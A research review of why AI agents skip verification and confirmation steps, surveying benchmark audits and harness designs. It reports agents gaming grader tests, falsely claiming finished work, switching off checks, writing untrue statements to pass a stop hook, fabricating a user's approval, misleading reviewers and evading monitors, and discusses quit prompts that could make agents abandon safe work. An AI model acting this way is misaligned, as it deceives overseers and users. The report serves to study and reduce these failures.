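Missing second looks and missing calculator calls together make up about 6% of the violations. The paper does not report how many of them occurred in perfect-scoring transcripts. Anywhere from none to 30 of the 48 could have lacked a second look. By contrast, 128 of the 140 transcripts broke the rule against combining text with a tool call. The other 12 did not, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect-scoring transcripts broke it. That violation alone could account for nearly all of the 83%.

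Missing confirmations are not counted separately, although some may be among the remaining 226 violations. The 83% figure is therefore good evidence that outcome scores miss broken rules, but it only weakly supports the claim that successful agents usually skip checks.

The number of violations is also a poor guide to their seriousness. o4-mini never combined text with a tool call, but it changed customers' accounts seven times without first verifying who they were, which neither of the other models did. In one of the cases where Claude skipped a calculator call, it added $248 and $259 correctly. Sharma and colleagues suggest that a model may skip such a call to save time or tokens, but they do not test this.

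### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, audited newer models on τ-bench: GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all from the second half of 2025. Each model attempted every task four times, and GPT-5 judged the transcripts, including its own. The method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, has four integrity checks:

- Policy compliance: did the agent's actions follow the policy?
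- Policy faithfulness: did the agent describe the policy correctly?
- Execution consistency: did the agent's account of its actions match its tool calls?
- Data faithfulness: did the facts it gave the customer match what the tools had returned?

Two more checks test whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered their questions. A success counts only if it passes all six checks.

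| Model and tasks | Original success rate | Success rate after the checks | Share of successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

One of the rejected successes is a clear case of skipped confirmation. A customer switched to a cheaper non-stop flight and asked Kimi to refund the difference to a travel certificate. The system rejected the certificate, so Kimi sent the $414 to a gift card without asking. The benchmark's expected result also used the gift card, so Kimi got full marks. If Kimi had asked and the customer had agreed, the final database would have been identical.

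In another case, Mistral told a customer that a cabin upgrade would cost $69. The customer agreed, and the system charged $209. Mistral had asked for confirmation, but it had estimated the price instead of looking it up. In a third case, which resembles that of the silent agent, Mistral offered to cancel a ticket against policy. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation before the agent could act, so the database stayed unchanged and the agent got full marks.

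Across the three models, Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected and agreed with the judge in 124 cases. They also sorted the errors, so the skipped steps can be counted, though a case could have several errors.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Kimi | Mistral | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated the policy | 11 | 22 | 25 | 33% |
| Misstated data | 2 | 8 | 27 | 21% |
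| Broke the policy | 13 | 14 | 23 | 28% |
| Account did not match actions | 7 | 1 | 14 | 12% |
| Ignored a wish or question | 4 | 1 | 6 | 6% |

More than half of the errors are misstatements. In many of the cases where the agent's account of what it did doesn't match its actions, the customer approved an action and the agent never carried it out. In at least four of these cases involving Mistral, the simulator had ended the conversation too early.

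Skipped checks fall mainly under broken policy. The judge has a code for a missing required check, but the paper combines it with forbidden actions and decisions. Most of the paper's examples are of forbidden behavior, such as offering compensation to a customer who does not qualify. Acting without confirmation can also count as ignoring a wish, as in one of Kimi's cases. Even if every error in these two groups were a skipped step, that would be 61 of 178 errors, or about a third, and the true share is probably much lower.

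A skipped check can also be labeled as another kind of error. The wrong upgrade price counts as misstated data, but the agent could have avoided the error by looking up the fare before asking the customer to agree.

### Agents that could run the grader's tests

In customer service, outcome scores do not measure how an agent reached the right result. In software, they can also miss that the agent has not built what the user requested. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. The task was to rebuild an interactive data table from one web framework, React, in another, Angular. The instructions specified a reusable library, meaning code that other programs can call.

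The researchers graded the work with 222 browser tests. The tests needed a table on a page to click on, so they ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests and see each one's name and result, but not its code.

Without access, the agents passed 148 to 189 tests, and their libraries were genuine but incomplete. With access, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those 11, the agent wrote functions such as sorting, row selection or column resizing directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own version was missing or unused.

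The researchers disabled the unused library functions and reran the tests to confirm that those functions played no part in the score. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run whose page did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed after the same change. A near-perfect score was therefore no evidence that the unused functions worked.

GPT-5.5 bypassed or omitted part of the library in five of its six runs with access to the tests, and Claude did so in two of six. Claude did so only under the looser of two sets of instructions. GPT-5.5 also did so in two of three runs under the stricter set, which described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". In one run under the looser set, GPT-5.5 reported a complete library with sorting and selection, although the project contained no library.

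These agents tested often, and one ran the suite 114 times, but they neglected whatever the suite did not cover. Claude wrote ten or eleven test files in each run without access to the suite, and none in the runs with access. An auditor who counted test runs would have rated these agents highly, so the auditor has to check which code the tests exercised, as in Greenblatt's unfinished conversion.

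Agents in the study also skipped checks in more ordinary ways. In the runs without access, the agents had instructions to verify their work against the original table, but none tried its library in a browser. One Claude agent decided against a browser test because "the unit tests cover the logic". Its library later failed 33 of the 222 tests. A GPT-5.5 agent with access opened the suite's help text once but never ran the tests, and its library failed 61. Ma and colleagues used one task and three runs per model in each condition, which is enough to show that agents skip such checks but not how often.

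### Newer audits

More recent audits still find many violations, at least among small models. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, had three language models label τ³-bench transcripts from two small open models by majority vote. This method found violations in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. On a separate set of office tasks, a more advanced model, GLM-5.2, broke a rule in only 8 of 60 runs. The tasks and rules were different, so the better model may not be the only reason for the lower rate. These totals cover violations of every kind, not just skipped verification and confirmation steps.

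*VAmoS Bench* (2026) tests voice agents that handle calls about payment cards. The agents must offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it, and agents across the field missed this step. Only grading the conversation and the tool log together revealed the omission.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examines the opposite situation, in which the outcome score reveals a failure that the agent's report does not. The researchers reviewed 45 tasks that Kimi K3 had failed on Terminal-Bench 4. In all 45, the agent's closing report said it had verified every requirement. In three, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and blamed something outside its own work, which then failed the grader's tests on that point. The harness had compressed the conversation in only one of 63 tasks, so lost context explains little of this. Some of the agents may have checked honestly and missed the fault, because none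 could see the grader's criteria.

Some new benchmarks grade both the result and the process. *CXBench* (2026), which covers customer service in regulated industries, gives a separate verdict for each. *BizAgentBench* (2026) fails an agent that lets a required cash reserve run short, even if later transactions restore the balance before the task ends.

### Why omissions are hard to prove

All these audits depend on the judge, which is usually a language model. Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 errors reported by their judge and confirmed 89%. Sharma and colleagues reviewed 13 reported violations and found no false alarms. Both checks covered only reported errors, so they do not show how many the judges missed.

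A judge that does well on τ-bench may also do much worse where violations are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of transcripts with a skipped check and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If 500 of 1,000 transcripts have a skipped check, it flags 450 correctly and 25 wrongly, so 95% of its flags are right. If only 50 do, it flags 45 correctly and about 48 wrongly, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

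An omission is also harder to prove than an action. One command in the transcript is enough to show that an agent deleted a file. To show that it did not ask first, the judge has to search the entire conversation for anything that could count as approval.

Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, tested fairly small models as judges of stored transcripts. Most of their rules forbid an action, so a script can determine the right answer by looking for a successful tool call. But one rule, against emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, requires the judge to confirm that an address is absent from the user's messages. A 31-billion-parameter model scored 0.63 on this rule, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.99 on a rule against spending more than $100. A smaller model scored 0.84 on the email rule when it read a short factual summary of the agent's actions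 instead of the full transcript, so the transcript's length is part of the difficulty.

Transcripts, such as exported chat histories, may also be incomplete. Half of the τ-bench transcripts that Nagarajan and colleagues gave their judges lacked the agent's tool calls.

Better records make some violations easier to detect. Hua and colleagues want agent providers to pay users automatically when an agent breaks a promise, so they need rules that a program can check. On the original τ³-bench logs, their program detected a violation in only 16% of one model's violating runs and 19% of the other's, partly because customers' consent appeared only in ordinary conversation. With extra records, including answers stored as data by a tool that asks for permission, it detected 63% and 58%. A stored approval still shows only which command the user approved. In the July file deletions, it would not have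 shown that the command was going to delete the user's home folder.

Auditors may also disagree about whether a check was necessary. Hua and colleagues' rules for office work require the agent to read a document before sharing it with outsiders. Their program flagged an agent that shared a document without reading it, but the model judges saw no violation because the user had explicitly asked the agent to share it. On these office tasks, the model judges and the human reviewers agreed in 24 of 30 sampled runs.

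A transcript doesn't always show whether an agent should have run a check. Whether Sophia's agent should have looked up her reservations again depends partly on how often the airline's cancellation tool reports success when it has failed. An auditor would need the tool's history to find out.

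## Whether saving effort is the real cause

A transcript can show that an agent skipped a check without showing why. Suppose the like-button agent makes its last edit and reports to the user without running the test suite, although the project's instruction file required it to run the suite first. Training may have taught it to save tokens. But the transcript could look much the same if the agent had avoided a test that might fail, lost track of the instruction, judged the change too safe to need testing, or found no workable way to run the suite. The remedy depends on the cause, since a faster test suite doesn't help an agent that has lost track of the instruction to run it.

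### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Which checks go missing | When | What the agent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving effort | Costly ones, whatever their likely result | When the check is large compared with the task | Possibly an open admission, which takes few tokens |
| Avoiding failure | Those likely to expose a fault, even quick ones | When the work is shaky or the test unreliable | Nothing, or a claim that hides the gap |
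| Losing track | Any, quick or costly | Long after the instruction, or once a summary has replaced it | Nothing about the gap |
| Misjudging the risk | Those on work that looks routine | When the danger is not obvious from the text | Nothing, or that no check was needed |
| No workable way to check | Those that need a missing or broken tool | Wherever the tool is missing | That it could not check, if it reports honestly |

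An agent that cannot check its work has not skipped the check, but an agent can also be wrong about what it can do. Tang and colleagues mention an agent that declined to take a screenshot even though it had Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser.

Saving effort and avoiding failure are harder to separate than the table suggests, because a failed test creates work. Suppose a test uses 1,000 tokens and a repair uses 20,000. Running the test then leads to an average of 2,000 tokens of work if it fails 5% of the time, and 11,000 if it fails half the time. An agent trying only to save tokens would therefore also skip the tests most likely to fail.

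The agent's report to the user is a better clue. "I did not run the tests" takes fewer than ten tokens, so leaving it out saves almost no effort. Greenblatt saw misleading reports with long lists of accomplishments, which took far more tokens. Still, an agent may skip a test for one reason and hide the omission for another, for instance because graders in training marked down reports that admitted gaps.

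### Agents that call a check disproportionate

The most direct evidence for the effort explanation comes from agent reasoning that Transluce quotes. In one session, a user started a workflow with required stages. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had explicitly asked for this workflow and that it should comply "even if the overhead feels disproportionate". It then called the job a small, well-defined fix and built the fix directly. The agent weighed the effort of the required steps against the size of the job, which makes this a routine violation in Reason's sense.

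Another agent found type errors in a project's test files. These are faults that software can detect without running the code. The agent considered fixing the errors or switching off the type check for those files, and chose to switch off the check "to quickly resolve the problem". Because the check had already run, the agent saved only the effort of fixing the errors.

Transluce found that agents often called such bypasses "pragmatic" or "expedient", especially when they described the change as minor. It attributes many of the severe cases to overeagerness, or pushing on towards the goal too readily. Overeagerness differs from laziness, although both can make an agent see a required review as an obstacle.

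These passages come from a narrow set of sessions. Transluce found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions, and almost half of the cases came from one developer, whose projects had unusually detailed review rules. Other agents gave no reason. One switched off a project's automatic checks on its first attempt to save a change, before any check had failed, and did not mention the checks in its reasoning. That looks like a habit, which the model could have learned from being rewarded for speed or from imitating human programmers.

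The same sessions also contain evidence that agents skipped tests because they misjudged the risk. Agents often argued that they could skip tests because the tests covered unrelated files or because the failures predated their changes. They seldom checked these claims, and in most cases Transluce could not tell whether the claims were true.

### Tests that might fail

Greenblatt observes that agents skip the parts most likely to fail and prefer narrow tests to end-to-end ones, which suggests avoidance more than saving effort. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt suspects that agents are most reluctant to test where a test can fail for reasons unrelated to the code. Such a failure makes the work look bad, and someone then has to investigate it.

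One case involving a dataset is harder to explain as an attempt to save effort. Greenblatt had agents write questions that required several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When Greenblatt asked to see the data, the agent presented a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When Greenblatt asked whether there were any issues, it named the flaw immediately, so finding the flaw evidently took little work. Greenblatt is unsure how much such cases reflect a drive to look successful and how much they reflect limited ability.

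End-to-end tests usually take the most effort and are the most likely to fail, so agents could prefer narrow tests either to save effort or to avoid failures. Agents don't always avoid tests that might fail. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, one agent ran the grader's suite 114 times. If agents do avoid failures, they probably do so mainly when they can finish without anyone seeing the failure.

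Greenblatt proposes a broader explanation, "apparent-success-seeking", in which training has left the model with a mix of habits that make its work look successful. Such an agent would write a long, impressive report and still leave out a test that nobody was going to inspect. This explains the concealment better than saving effort does. It is also harder to refute, because almost any undisclosed skip makes the work look better.

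### What the coded causes can show

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 assign causes to the 16,118 breakdowns in their logs. Some breakdowns have more than one cause.

| Cause | Share of breakdowns |
|---|---|
| The agent did not follow an instruction it had clearly received | 36.49% |
| The log does not reveal the cause | 26.85% |
| The instruction was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.36% |
| The agent acted before it knew enough about the project | 11.11% |
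| The agent expanded the task | 9.47% |
| The agent lost earlier context | 4.30% |
| A default habit overrode an explicit instruction | 2.44% |

Saving effort is not among the categories. The largest is a catch-all that describes the disobedience without explaining it. It would include both an agent that skipped a required test run to save tokens and one that skipped it to avoid a possible failure. The percentages also cover breakdowns of every kind, so they are not estimates of why agents skip checks. The log did not show the cause in 48.17% of cases where an agent reported inaccurately on its own work, the group closest to this report's subject.

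The 11.11% figure for premature action is only slightly more informative. This cause was most common when agents misdiagnosed a problem, for example by blaming stored temporary files for an error in one source file. An agent may stop investigating because further reading uses tokens or because its first guess already looks right, and the log would be the same in either case.

The 4.30% figure for lost context may understate how often agents lose track of instructions, because the researchers gave GPT-5.4 every user message in full, including messages that the harness might have removed from the agent's own context. A lost instruction could therefore have been counted as a disobeyed one. However, broken constraints made up 49.49% of breakdowns in command-line sessions and 32.26% in code editors, while lost context was about equally common in both. Greenblatt's agents also still had the relevant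 facts, since they admitted unfinished work as soon as someone asked.

All these shares are approximate. GPT-5.4's cause labels matched the ones two experts had agreed on in 72% of a sample, and the experts had initially agreed with each other in only 65%.

### Changing only the price or the likely result

Researchers could separate the explanations by stopping the like-button agent just after its last edit, copying the session several hundred times and letting each copy continue under slightly different conditions. Every copy would have the same code, and therefore the same chance of an error in it.

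In some copies of the task, the test suite would finish in ten seconds and print one line, and in others it would take twenty minutes and print 30,000 tokens. If the agent skipped the slow suite more often, it would be responding to the added time and output. In some copies, the researchers could also tell the agent that the suite often fails for reasons unrelated to the code. Because a failure could mean extra work for the agent, they would add in half of those copies that a colleague will investigate any failure. If the agent still avoided the unreliable suite when a colleague would investigate, it would be avoiding the failure itself.

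Other copies would test the remaining explanations. A reminder just before the final report should help an agent that has lost track. Stating the damage a broken button would do should help one that has misjudged the risk, and a working one-line test command should help one that had no usable tool. The differences may be small, so the researchers would need many runs, about 290 per condition for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% skip rate from a 20% one.

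No published study appears to have done this with a coding agent. The closest is *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), which gave four models a series of imaginary launch decisions in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection. For each system, a model could inspect safety evidence first or launch immediately. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and a cancelled one earned nothing.

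In a set of 50 scenarios, all four models inspected the evidence every time when there was no point penalty for doing so. Tafveez then deducted 60 points for inspecting and left the system, the likelihood of a problem and its severity unchanged. The inspection rate fell to 72% for Claude Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for OpenAI's o3.

The number of points deducted for a check can therefore be enough on its own to make a model stop checking. Not every skip in the experiment was a mistake, though. If every problem would have caused a failed launch, finding one saves 150 points, so a 60-point check is worthwhile only when the chance of a problem exceeds 40%.

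Tafveez also tested whether models avoid knowledge that would oblige them to act. In one condition, inspection was free, but a model that found a problem had to deal with it, which might delay or cancel the launch. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still inspected every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90% of cases. o3's inspection rate fell to 40%, but recovered to 86% when it still had to deal with problems but the threat of cancellation was removed. Tafveez concludes that the models mostly did not avoid the knowledge itself, and that o3 responded to the threatened loss of points. A failing test can similarly threaten a coding agent's reward, so o3's result gives the avoidance explanation some support, though from only one model.

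There is also some evidence that agents skip checks because they misjudge risk. When Tafveez raised the stated chance of a problem from 10% to 70% in the larger benchmark, inspection rose by at most 21 percentage points. Severity had a far stronger effect, with o3 inspecting in 15% of cases when any problem would be negligible and in 89% when it would be severe. A model that responds so weakly to likelihood will tend to check too little where errors are common.

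Each scenario was a single decision with the prices given in the prompt, and the evidence was about someone else's system. By contrast, an agent deciding whether to test its own code has to notice that a check is missing, and the test may expose its own mistake. Tafveez also chose some of the 50 scenarios because models had been sensitive to how the evidence was presented.

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), another experiment with explicit prices, found mostly unnecessary checks rather than skipped ones. Models could pay to test an imperfect collaborator before relying on it, and the test was worth its price in 42 of 74 scenarios. Claude Haiku skipped a worthwhile test in eight of those 42 and a Qwen model in five, but most models also paid for tests they did not need. In one scenario where skipping was best, six of the seven models tested anyway, which raised the expected cost from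 10.009 to 10.262. These models had no general tendency to save effort on checks, so if coding agents have one, it probably depends on the setting.

### Reasons that don't match the decision

The sentence about disproportionate overhead may accurately explain why the agent skipped the workflow. Or, like the PocketOS agent's confession, it may be a plausible justification that played no part in the choice.

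Tafveez compared what models mentioned with what changed their decisions. The experiment reran cases in which a model had skipped the inspection, with one feature of the scenario changed. Removing the price reversed 91% to 100% of these decisions, and the models nearly always mentioned the change. Their explanations therefore usually included price when it was the cause.

Other edits gave a different result. One replaced vague background records with a named report that might exist, keeping the price, likelihood and severity the same. This reversed 48% to 80% of the decisions, but the models mentioned it in only 20% to 68% of their explanations. When the chance of a problem was raised, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned it in over 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in 30% of cases.

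Part of this gap may come from the design, because a number is easier to mention than a change of wording. Still, when an agent's reasoning cites the effort a check takes, that is some evidence that effort mattered. An agent whose reasoning never mentions a possible failure may still have been avoiding one. Greenblatt's agents typically left out work without stating any reason, so there is often no explanation to interpret.

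Of the five explanations, saving effort has the best experimental support, because models stopped checking when researchers made checks take more effort. It fits the skipped workflow on a small fix well. It is an incomplete explanation for large tasks that are hard to grade, where agents also conceal what they left out, and the available evidence cannot distinguish saving effort from avoidance in those cases.

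### Whether more capable models skip less

If skips came mainly from poor judgement or lost context, better models should make fewer of them. Greenblatt's comparison of two Claude models is mixed evidence on this. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed only moderately better than Opus 4.5 at finishing its tasks, apart from the benefit of its larger context window. But Greenblatt saw far more outright cheating from Opus 4.6, in well over half of the attempts on some kinds of task. The models may differ less than this suggests, because Greenblatt switched to tasks that invited more cheating at about the time Opus 4.6 came out.

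Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. The forecast is for tasks as difficult for the future model as Greenblatt's tasks were for the models of the time. Greenblatt is more confident about agents that stop early than about agents that oversell, and thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

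Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. In environments the models shared, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, 0.16% to 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1.

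These rates are low partly because the classifier flags only clear contradictions. Like Transluce's judge, it does not count tests that an agent skips without mentioning them. The shared environments are also the older ones, which newer models may find easier, and Greenblatt argues that such problems appear mainly near the limit of a model's ability. However, the rate also fell across each model's full set of training tasks, from about 0.45% for Opus 4.6 to 0.20% for Claude Fable 5.

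Data Science Dojo, a training company, describes a test in which models answered questions and kept notes for later tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 verified 7% to 33% of its answers, while Fable 5 verified up to 73%. The Fable 5 figure comes from its strongest runs, so the typical difference is probably smaller.

Newer models can also check too much. Opus 4.8 paid for or requested the evidence in 85% of Tafveez's cases where any problem would have been negligible. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi reports that Anthropic attributes Opus 5's weaker biology results partly to the model checking its own work unproductively.

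In Anthropic's simulated tests, Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completion than earlier models and ignored explicit constraints less often, but it was slightly more likely than Opus 5, an earlier and cheaper model, to bypass a requirement for human approval. It was less likely to do so than Mythos 5, so neither capability nor release date reliably predicts whether a model will skip an approval step.

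### Fewer skips, or skips that are harder to see

The rate of detected problems can fall because agents skip fewer checks or because monitors miss more of the skipped checks. The share of contradictory reports fell by about 70% from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1. Suppose one model skipped checks in 10% of sessions and a monitor caught 80% of those cases, while a later model skipped checks in 6% of sessions and the monitor caught 40%. The detected rate would fall by 70%, from 8% to 2.4%, but the true rate would fall by only 40%.

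Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 can control what appears in its visible reasoning more reliably than nearly all earlier Claude models. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. In some tests, Mythos 5.1 was also better than every other model at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic has not shown that the model uses these abilities to hide skipped checks.

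A simple count can miss a skipped confirmation. In one incident during Anthropic's internal use, Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, tried to delete a computing job, which required the user's explicit approval. The agent made up a quotation in which the user approved the deletion. A program that only looked for an approval would have recorded a confirmation step. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored.

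Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by relying less on what the model writes. The harness can record every test command run after the last edit and store approvals where only the user can write them. Researchers can also mix transcripts containing known skipped steps into ordinary ones and measure how many of those skips their monitor finds for each new model. No developer appears to have published these counts across successive models.

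## Checklists, reviewers and enforced gates

Rewards for checking can change an agent's habits, but only a company that trains the model can use them. Everyone else has to change what surrounds the model, for instance by rewording its instructions, keeping signs of pressure out of its prompts or limiting what its tools can do. These measures differ in how much they rely on the agent's cooperation. An instruction to run the tests does nothing if the agent ignores it, but a database that keeps deleted data for two days protects the user even if the agent deletes something without checking.

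Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 methods of adding checks to a coding agent's work. They ran seven models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K2.7-Code, on 31 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and about 30 program-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They planned for each model to attempt each task three times with each method and three times with no added checking. Without added checking, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks.

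The table gives average gains in percentage points for 13 of the designs. Costs are multiples of the cost without added checking.

| Design | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| Instruction in the user's request | +1.2 | −1.1 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| Reminders during the work (three designs) | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12 | 0.85–0.89 |
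| Request to recheck, sent early | +4.8 | +4.1 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| First attempt to finish rejected (three designs) | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76 | 1.48–1.56 |
| Separate reviewer (four designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25 | 1.00–1.04 |

In the other four designs, the harness prompted the agent to inspect or test its work when it tried to finish. These designs raised scores by 0.7 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench and by almost nothing on SWE-bench.

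For a single model, one percentage point is about one run, so the averages are more reliable than the results for individual models. The study measures whether the finished work passes an automatic grader, not whether the agent skipped a check. A gain could come from more checks, better checks or more time on the task.

### Instructions and permission to quit

Zhang and colleagues instructed the agent to run its work as a user would, inspect the output and fix any defects. The instruction worked better in the system prompt, which holds the harness's standing instructions, than in the user's request. On one task, it led MiniMax-M2.5 to return to a requirement that it had otherwise missed. But a check can also damage the work. On another task, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a repository to prepare for an extra test and lost a script the deployment needed. It failed that task, which it passed without the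 instruction.

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt reports that instructions alone did little on larger tasks. Greenblatt's instructions strongly told the agent to be thorough and to overcome its bias towards stopping early, but the agent often ignored them and stopped anyway.

An agent can also follow an instruction to test without testing anything useful. In *agentic testing*, Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol write a program for Zstd, a file-compression format, under 26 different prompts. Most prompts named a testing method or tool, and one added no instruction. Luu ran each prompt 80 times at each of two effort levels and counted how often the program passed every hidden test. No prompt did much better than the rest, and the one without an added instruction did well above average.

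The agents mostly used the named methods superficially. For example, one agent used Verus, a tool for proving that code meets its specification, to prove that three numbers lay within a range after assuming that they did. Agents told to use QuickCheck, which tests general properties of a program on random inputs, tested only one property in 63 of 160 runs. Those told to write tests first wrote twice as many tests as usual, but their programs were correct less often than average.

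An instruction can also tell the agent when to give up. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, with tools that included bank accounts and smart locks. The user's requests were harmless but left out something important. In one example, the agent has to give Alice Smith delivery access to a home and could easily let in the wrong person.

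One prompt told the agent that it could quit at any time and explain why. A stricter prompt required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another model scored each session from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. The first prompt raised the average safety score by 0.17. The stricter prompt raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

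| Model | Safety, no quit option | Safety, strict prompt | Helpfulness, no quit option | Helpfulness, strict prompt | Tasks quit, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0% |

The 0.03 averages a loss of about 0.10 points of helpfulness in the six proprietary models and a gain of 0.04 in the six open ones, most of which seldom quit. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, so the strict prompt could not protect its users. Every task was risky by design, so the study does not show how often the prompt would make an agent abandon ordinary, safe work. An agent that applied the prompt literally to the like button task might never start, since almost any edit to a live website could have negative consequences.

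### Checklists and reminders

Agents seldom check one edit before making the next. Zhang and colleagues found that, in runs without added checking, agents used a recognisable checking command after only 6.2% to 13.6% of editing turns, before the next editing turn or the end of the run. Many small edits don't need a separate check, and the researchers may have missed some checks because they did not recognise the commands.

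A reminder, unlike an instruction at the start, arrives when there is something to check. When the harness sent one right after an edit, worded as a user message, the agents ran a recognisable check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time. All three reminder designs also reduced the amount of text the agents wrote, by 14% to 25% on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because the agents found errors before building on them. But a reminder does not ensure that the agent checks the right thing. DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that its rewritten query returned the correct output but overlooked the task's speed requirement.

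Greenblatt used a longer checklist at the end of each task to make the agent review whether it had completed its instructions. This helped somewhat with Opus 4.5, but the agent would work through part of the list, fix some of the problems and rush through the remaining items. Greenblatt then required it to restart the list after making fixes, and had to repeat this rule forcefully before the agent obeyed it. The agent also tended to record a problem as a limitation or as future work instead of fixing it.

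With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist seemed to make the results worse overall, because the agent spent too long on unproductive items. Without one, the agent skipped parts of the task for no good reason. Greenblatt found no wording that reliably avoided both problems, and settled on a shorter checklist with separate checks by other agents.

These are one user's impressions, and the tasks changed between the two models. A simple explanation would be that a fixed checklist takes about as much effort with a better model but prevents fewer errors, so the extra items take more effort than they save, like the second test run in the earlier example.

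### A required statement before exit

A harness can also prevent an agent from finishing until the agent declares that it has done the checks. Greenblatt did this with a stop hook, a small program that runs when the agent tries to end its session. The agent could exit only by writing a set statement, something like "I have thoroughly completed the task and gone through the entire checklist".

Without the hook, the agent did not follow the checklist well. With it, the agent sometimes wrote the statement even when it was plainly false. The hook could detect the words but not whether they were true, so an agent could get past it by writing a dozen words instead of doing an hour's work.

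Zhang and colleagues tried the blunter method of having the harness reject the agent's first attempt to finish, whether or not the work was good. This raised scores by up to 6.2 points but increased costs by 48% to 76%. When the rejection looked like a message from the user, the agents typically took another 12 to 19 steps and changed files in 86% to 96% of the runs. MiniMax-M2.5 used the extra steps to find and fix a search pattern that missed dates written before an internet address.

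An agent whose work is already correct may also start changing it, because the rejection does not identify a fault. A milder request to recheck can do harm too. After one, Kimi-K2.7-Code tested a deployment by publishing test content to the branches it served, left the content there and failed the task.

### A second model as reviewer

In Zhang and colleagues' four review designs, a cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, reviewed the agent's work. It started with a fresh context and received the task and the agent's changes. It could run its own tests in the agent's workspace but was not allowed to edit the work. It then sent its findings to the agent, which revised the work before the harness accepted it.

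These designs gave the best combination of accuracy and cost in the study. They also did well on 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as building a game or a spreadsheet, where people compared the results without knowing which design had produced them. The reviewed versions beat the unreviewed ones by a net 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points. A request to recheck gained a net 2.7 points, while instructions and reminders led to small losses.

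The reviewers made up for skipped checks and also found faults that the agents' own tests had missed. On a task to modernise an old COBOL program, Qwen3.7-Max tested its new version on valid and invalid transactions. The tests passed, but none covered a calculation with a negative result. The reviewer tried one and found that the new version wrote a minus sign where the old format had no room for it. The agent reproduced the fault and repaired it.

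More review raised accuracy further but cost more. On Terminal-Bench, a single reviewer brought accuracy to 62.7% at $0.47 per run. Four reviewers working separately brought it to 65.8% at $0.62, or about $5 for each additional task solved. Four successive rounds with one reviewer brought it to 66.1% but cost $0.77, because the agent had to resume work after each round. Reviews also take time. In one run, the reviewer correctly reported a fault, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before finishing the repair.

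In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt also found reviewers helpful, but much easier to mislead. Agents sometimes wrote descriptions of their work that convinced a reviewer they had achieved something they had not. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Reviewers' ratings could also be a poor measure of progress, because runs that cheated and exaggerated looked better despite achieving less.

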